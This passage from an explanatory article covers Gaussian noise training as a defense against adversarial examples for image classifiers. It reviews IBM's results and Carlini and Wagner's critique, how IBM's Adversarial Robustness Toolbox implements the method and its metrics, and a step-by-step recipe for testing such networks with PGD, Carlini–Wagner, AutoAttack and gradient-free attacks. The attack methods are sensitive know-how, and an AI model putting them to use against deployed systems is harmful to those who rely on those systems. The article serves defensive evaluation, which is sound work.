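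Nearly all the gain came from noise training. The cap helped a little by itself, but adding it to noise training made no clear difference, lowering the figure on MNIST and raising it by 0.01 on CIFAR-10. The IBM team's transfer results on CIFAR-10 look similar, with noise training alone beating the combination under all five attacks.

Carlini and Wagner urged researchers to try adaptive white-box attacks, which are designed for the specific defense, before claiming robustness. This defense failed even against an attack that hadn't been adapted to it. They added that even when the attacker doesn't know the defended network's parameters, a fair test requires generating the adversarial examples on a copy of the defense. The IBM team's black-box experiments instead generated them on an undefended network.

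The later papers discussed below mention no reply from Zantedeschi and colleagues, whose two security-conference talks that November both came before the critique.

### Why FGSM gave a larger gain

On MNIST, the gain was 2.3 times under FGSM and about 1.3 times under the Carlini–Wagner attack. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first averages relative distortions for reaching any wrong label, the second averages absolute distortions for reaching a randomly chosen one, and the networks differed. Dividing by the image's length should roughly cancel out in a ratio, though, so the difference in units probably explains little of the gap.

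Gradient masking by saturated BReLU units is one possible explanation. It fits the results for the cap alone, which more than halved the CNN's error rate under FGSM at ε = 0.1 but increased the Carlini–Wagner distortion by only 5%. Neither team tested this explanation, and the capped CNN doesn't show the symptom that Tramèr and colleagues found in their Inception v3 network, which was fooled more often by adversarial examples from other networks than by its own. The capped CNN's accuracy was 87.74% on its own examples and at least 90.16% on those from other networks.

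Saturated BReLU units also can't explain most of the gap, because noise training without the cap already raised empirical robustness to 0.440, or 2.2 times the undefended level. Part of the reason may be that FGSM wastes distortion on pixels that barely affect the loss. For a given L2 length, a small step raises the loss most when it follows the gradient. If the gradient is spread evenly over k of an image's n pixels and is almost zero elsewhere, FGSM raises the loss only about √(k/n) times as much as that step. If noise training narrowed the gradient from the whole image to a quarter of it, FGSM would need about twice the distortion, even if the nearest class boundary hadn't moved. This is a conjecture too, but if it's right, the FGSM score could double without hidden gradients or much added security.

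### Later tests of noise training

In 2019, Ford and colleagues cited the IBM paper and tested noise training against a stronger attack than FGSM. They trained a much larger network on CIFAR-10 and another on ImageNet, varying the noise level from image to image and leaving out the cap. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), took up to 100 gradient steps, pulling the image back whenever it exceeded the distortion budget. They concluded that noise training "moderately improves adversarial robustness" and that adversarial training improves it more. This agrees with Carlini and Wagner's distortion figures, which also showed a real benefit, but a smaller one than the IBM paper suggested.

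Noise training was more clearly useful against random damage to images. On a set of CIFAR-10 images with many kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, training with noise levels up to σ = 0.1 raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 81.2%, about the same as adversarial training (80.9%). But it greatly reduced accuracy on some kinds of corruption, for example from 92.2% to 58.9% on images with altered contrast. On clean ImageNet photographs, training with noise at σ = 0.4 reduced accuracy slightly, from 75.9% to 74.2%.

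Training with Gaussian noise helped less in industrial inspection, where a detector gives each image an anomaly score and should rank defective items above normal ones. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, added Gaussian noise to the training of two leading detectors and attacked them with PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 2/255. On clean images the detectors had average AUCs of 99.2 and 97.8, where 100 is a perfect ranking and 50 is chance. Under attack the averages fell to 0.45 and 2.7, so the attack had almost completely reversed the rankings. Without noise training, the same detectors scored about zero under attack. These systems differ greatly from a digit classifier, so the result shows only that the modest benefit seen in classification doesn't carry over everywhere.

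For scale, RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers by their accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. It uses AutoAttack, a combination of white-box and black-box attacks. An ordinary network scores 0.0%, and the network that Madry and colleagues trained against a multi-step attack scores 44.04%. The best score is 73.71%, for a 2024 network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.68%. It still held first place in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

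The leaderboard's L2 track is closer to Carlini and Wagner's measurements. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists a network that keeps 87.28% accuracy against any L2 distortion up to 0.5 that AutoAttack can find. The IBM defense's average distortion of 0.67 on CIFAR-10 was for attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label. Reaching the easiest wrong label takes less distortion, so the defended network would probably misclassify many images within the 0.5 limit.

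## The noise method in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

Zantedeschi and colleagues ended both of their security-conference talks in November 2017 by announcing that they would soon open-source "nemesis", a library of attacks and defenses. On 17 April 2018, IBM Research Ireland released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free Python library for attacking and defending machine-learning models. IBM's announcement, *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* (2018), lists only one paper as further reading, the one the team had presented at AISec.

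### From nemesis to ART

ART is probably nemesis under a new name, but this is an inference. Neither IBM's announcement nor the library's early page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, mentions nemesis. The best evidence is in the library's white paper, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, where Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) note in a footnote that Zantedeschi contributed to ART during an internship at IBM Research Ireland. She and Rawat are among the paper's co-authors. The internship was in 2017, so the team was already writing code for the library around the time it announced nemesis.

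The toolbox's contents also match the paper's. IBM's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART v0.1)*, the PyPI page for version 0.2.2, lists FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, along with all four defenses that the paper compares with its own. The page credits Gaussian data augmentation to Zantedeschi and colleagues.

The first release seems not to have included the noise method, although the announcement cited the paper. The release notes reproduced in NewReleases' *ART 0.2.0* list Gaussian augmentation as new in that version. Version 0.2.0 came out before the first white paper, which appeared in July 2018.

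The cap on each unit's output is not among the defense modules listed for version 0.2.2 or version 1.0.0. *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* does mention changing a network's architecture to stop adversarial signals from spreading through its layers, and cites the AISec paper for this kind of change. The cap was probably left out because it is part of the network itself, while most of ART's early defenses only transformed images or labels. Version 0.2.0 also removed the library's built-in networks, so users had to supply their own, and they can add the cap there. In PyTorch this takes one line, because the existing Hardtanh function becomes a bounded ReLU when its limits are 0 and 1.

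### What the class does

The noise method is a class called GaussianAugmentation. In version 0.2.2 it had two parameters: sigma, the standard deviation of the noise, and ratio, the number of noisy copies per original image. The class does not need to be fitted to the data. It takes a set of images and returns the originals followed by the noisy copies. If the user provides labels, it also returns matching labels for all the images.

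With the 60,000 MNIST training images, a ratio of 1 adds 60,000 noisy copies, making 120,000 images. A ratio of 10, which matches the paper's setting, adds 600,000, making 660,000. At four bytes per pixel, the enlarged set is about 2.1 gigabytes. The same ratio turns CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into 550,000, or about 6.8 gigabytes. Each call produces one fixed set of copies, so a user who wants fresh noise on every pass through the data has to call the class again each time.

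The default sigma of 1 is too large for pixels between 0 and 1, where the paper used at most 0.3. At sigma = 1, the noise on an MNIST image has a typical L2 norm of 28 before clipping, which equals the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. If the pixels run from 0 to 255, noise at the default sigma is almost invisible, and matching the paper's 0.3 would take a sigma of 76.5.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.preprocessor* page, part of the project's current documentation, describes three further settings:

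- `augmentation` decides whether the class keeps the originals and adds noisy copies (the default) or replaces each image with a noisy version. In the second case it ignores the ratio.
- `clip_values` sets the allowed range of pixel values. By default there is no range, so noise can push a black pixel below 0.
- `apply_fit` and `apply_predict` decide whether an ART classifier uses the defense during training, prediction or both. The defaults are training only.

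The page calls the ratio a "percentage" but then explains that a ratio of 1 doubles the dataset. It also says that when `augmentation` is off, a classifier adds noise only at prediction, yet the listed defaults for `apply_fit` and `apply_predict` are the same whether it is on or off. Anyone who wants noise at prediction should set both explicitly. Even then, one noisy prediction per image has none of the guarantees of randomized smoothing, which ART provides separately.

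### Missing warnings

In the July 2018 white paper, Nicolae and colleagues called the method's "independence from the attack strategy" an important advantage. Carlini and Wagner had broken the defense with an existing attack almost eight months earlier. The phrase means only that the training doesn't use an attack, but a developer choosing a defense could easily take it to mean protection against any attack.

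The current documentation no longer includes this claim, but it has no warning about the method's limits either. Ten of the sixteen preprocessing defenses on the page, including feature squeezing, label smoothing and JPEG compression, have a note to "keep in mind the limitations of defences". The note links to a general guide on evaluating defenses and, in most cases, to a paper on the limitations. Gaussian augmentation has no such note, although Carlini and Wagner's critique would be an obvious paper to link to. This looks like an oversight rather than an endorsement, since five other defenses, such as MP3 and video compression, also lack one.

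### The library's versions of the paper's measures

ART also took over two of the paper's measures, empirical robustness and loss sensitivity. For a classifier C and an attack that turns each image xᵢ into xᵢ′, the white paper defines empirical robustness as

ER = (1/|I|) Σ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖ₚ / ‖xᵢ‖ₚ, summed over the images in I

where I contains only the images whose label the attack changed. Leaving out the failures can make the score misleading in either direction. Suppose an attack needs a relative alteration of 0.1 to change the labels of five images and 0.5 for another five. The score is 0.3. If a defense makes the second five impossible to fool, they drop out of the average and the score falls to 0.1, though the network is now safer. If a defense instead hides the gradients around the first five, so that the attack fails on them, the score rises to 0.5. A stronger attack could still fool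 those five with an alteration of 0.1.

If Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat calculated their scores in the same way, they compared averages over different images, roughly half of the test set for the undefended network but only about a quarter for the network trained on noise. Publishing the attack's success rate next to the score would at least reveal the problem.

In version 0.2.2, FGSM was the only attack available for this measure, so that attack's weaknesses affected the score. The score also depends on p, which sets the distance measure. ART uses the attack's own distance measure if it has one and Euclidean distance otherwise, while the paper always used Euclidean distance. If every pixel in a digit with 100 white pixels and 684 black ones moves by 0.1 toward gray, the relative alteration is 0.28 in Euclidean distance but 0.1 if p is infinity, which counts only the largest change.

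Loss sensitivity changed between versions. In the paper it is the average length of the gradient of the loss. The white paper for version 0.2.2 used the gradient of the winning class's logit instead:

LS = (1/n) Σ ‖∇Z_C(xᵢ)(xᵢ)‖₂

By version 1.0.0, Nicolae and colleagues had replaced this with the gradient of the loss, as in the paper, although the accompanying text still referred to logits. According to the toolbox's documentation, the current function requires the correct labels, which fits the newer definition.

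The two definitions can give opposite results. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 changes no labels, but it raises the older measure tenfold and, on images that the network classifies correctly by a clear margin, shrinks the newer one almost to zero. Scores from versions 0.2.2 and 1.0.0 are therefore not comparable.

A third measure in the library, CLEVER, avoids this problem. It estimates how far an image can move before its label changes to a particular class y:

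γ = min{(Z_C(x)(x) − Z_y(x)) / μ̂, R}

The numerator is the winning class's lead over y. To get μ̂, the program picks random points within distance R of the image, measures how steeply the lead changes at each, and uses the largest values to estimate the steepest slope in that region. With a lead of 3 and an estimated slope of 2, γ is 1.5, provided R is at least that large. Multiplying the logits by 10 also multiplies the lead and the slope by 10, so γ stays the same. CLEVER gives only an estimate because random points can miss a narrow, steep region that an attacker would find, just as random noise can during training.

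### Testing a noise-trained network with stronger attacks

When ART came out, Muppidi (2018), the chief technology officer of IBM Security, wrote that security teams could use it to launch multiple attacks and select the most effective defenses. However, which defense looks most effective depends on the attacks. The paper's results suggest that a team that ran only FGSM might well choose noise training. ART's documentation now lists dozens of attacks, including several much stronger than FGSM, and a user could test a noise-trained network with them as follows.

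1. Train one network on the noisy images and an identical one on the originals, to show how much the noise contributes. For a fair comparison with adversarial training, train a third using ART's version of the multi-step method of Madry and colleagues. The adversarial trainer in version 0.2.2 generated its examples once, before training began, which makes it a weaker rival.
2. Wrap each network in the ART classifier class for its framework and specify the range of pixel values. The wrapper gives the attacks access to predictions and gradients. Measure accuracy on clean test images, without added noise.
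3. Run FGSM and then projected gradient descent (PGD) with the same limit on distortion. Increase the number of PGD steps until accuracy stops falling. If PGD does worse than FGSM, the gradients may be misleading or the attack's settings may be wrong. As a further check, allow each pixel to change by 0.5. An attacker could then turn every image the same shade of gray, so accuracy above chance means that the attack is failing.
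4. Run the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack on each network with enough iterations that the distortion stops shrinking. Compare both the average distortion and the success rate. This repeats Carlini and Wagner's 2017 test.
5. Run AutoAttack, followed by attacks that need no gradients. Square Attack alters random square patches and keeps the changes that help, using only the network's scores. HopSkipJump needs only the final label. If either succeeds where the gradient-based attacks failed, the gradients were hiding weaknesses. This matters most for a network that also has the cap, because units above the ceiling pass back no gradient.
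6. Count an image as fooled if any attack succeeded within the distortion limit. If PGD fools the network on images 1 to 50 out of 100 and Square Attack on images 41 to 60, the network's accuracy is at most 40%, not 50%.
7. Record the version of ART. Nicolae and colleagues promise consistent benchmark results only while the first two parts of the version number stay the same.

By default, ART adds no noise at prediction, so attacks can use the network's exact gradients. If the user turns on noise at prediction, a single gradient reflects only one random draw, and an attack that follows it may fail for that reason alone. For a fairer test, ART includes tools that average gradients over many draws of Gaussian noise, a technique called expectation over transformation.

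### The library today

IBM moved ART to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's organization for open-source AI projects, in July 2020, according to the project's Linux Foundation page. IBM Research's post about version 1.4, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, says the donation was meant to bring AI and security specialists together to build such tools. By then the library had more than 40 contributors and had grown beyond altered images to cover poisoned training data, theft of a model through repeated queries, and attempts to extract private information about the people in a training set.

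The toolbox's latest version as of June 2026 was 1.20.1, released on 7 July 2025, according to the download tracker pepy.tech. The site counted about 1.9 million total downloads. That count includes automated downloads and doesn't measure how many users tried the noise method. The most recent change to the code was on 12 December 2025, according to OpenTrain AI.

Gaussian data augmentation is almost certainly still in the current release. The documentation includes it, but is partly out of date, since the front page still lists support for MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow, which the developers removed in version 1.20.0. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, they removed only those two frameworks and the tools that depended on them. GaussianAugmentation works on NumPy arrays and needs neither framework.

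Gaussian augmentation is also among the defenses in AdvBox, an open-source toolbox from the Chinese technology company Baidu.
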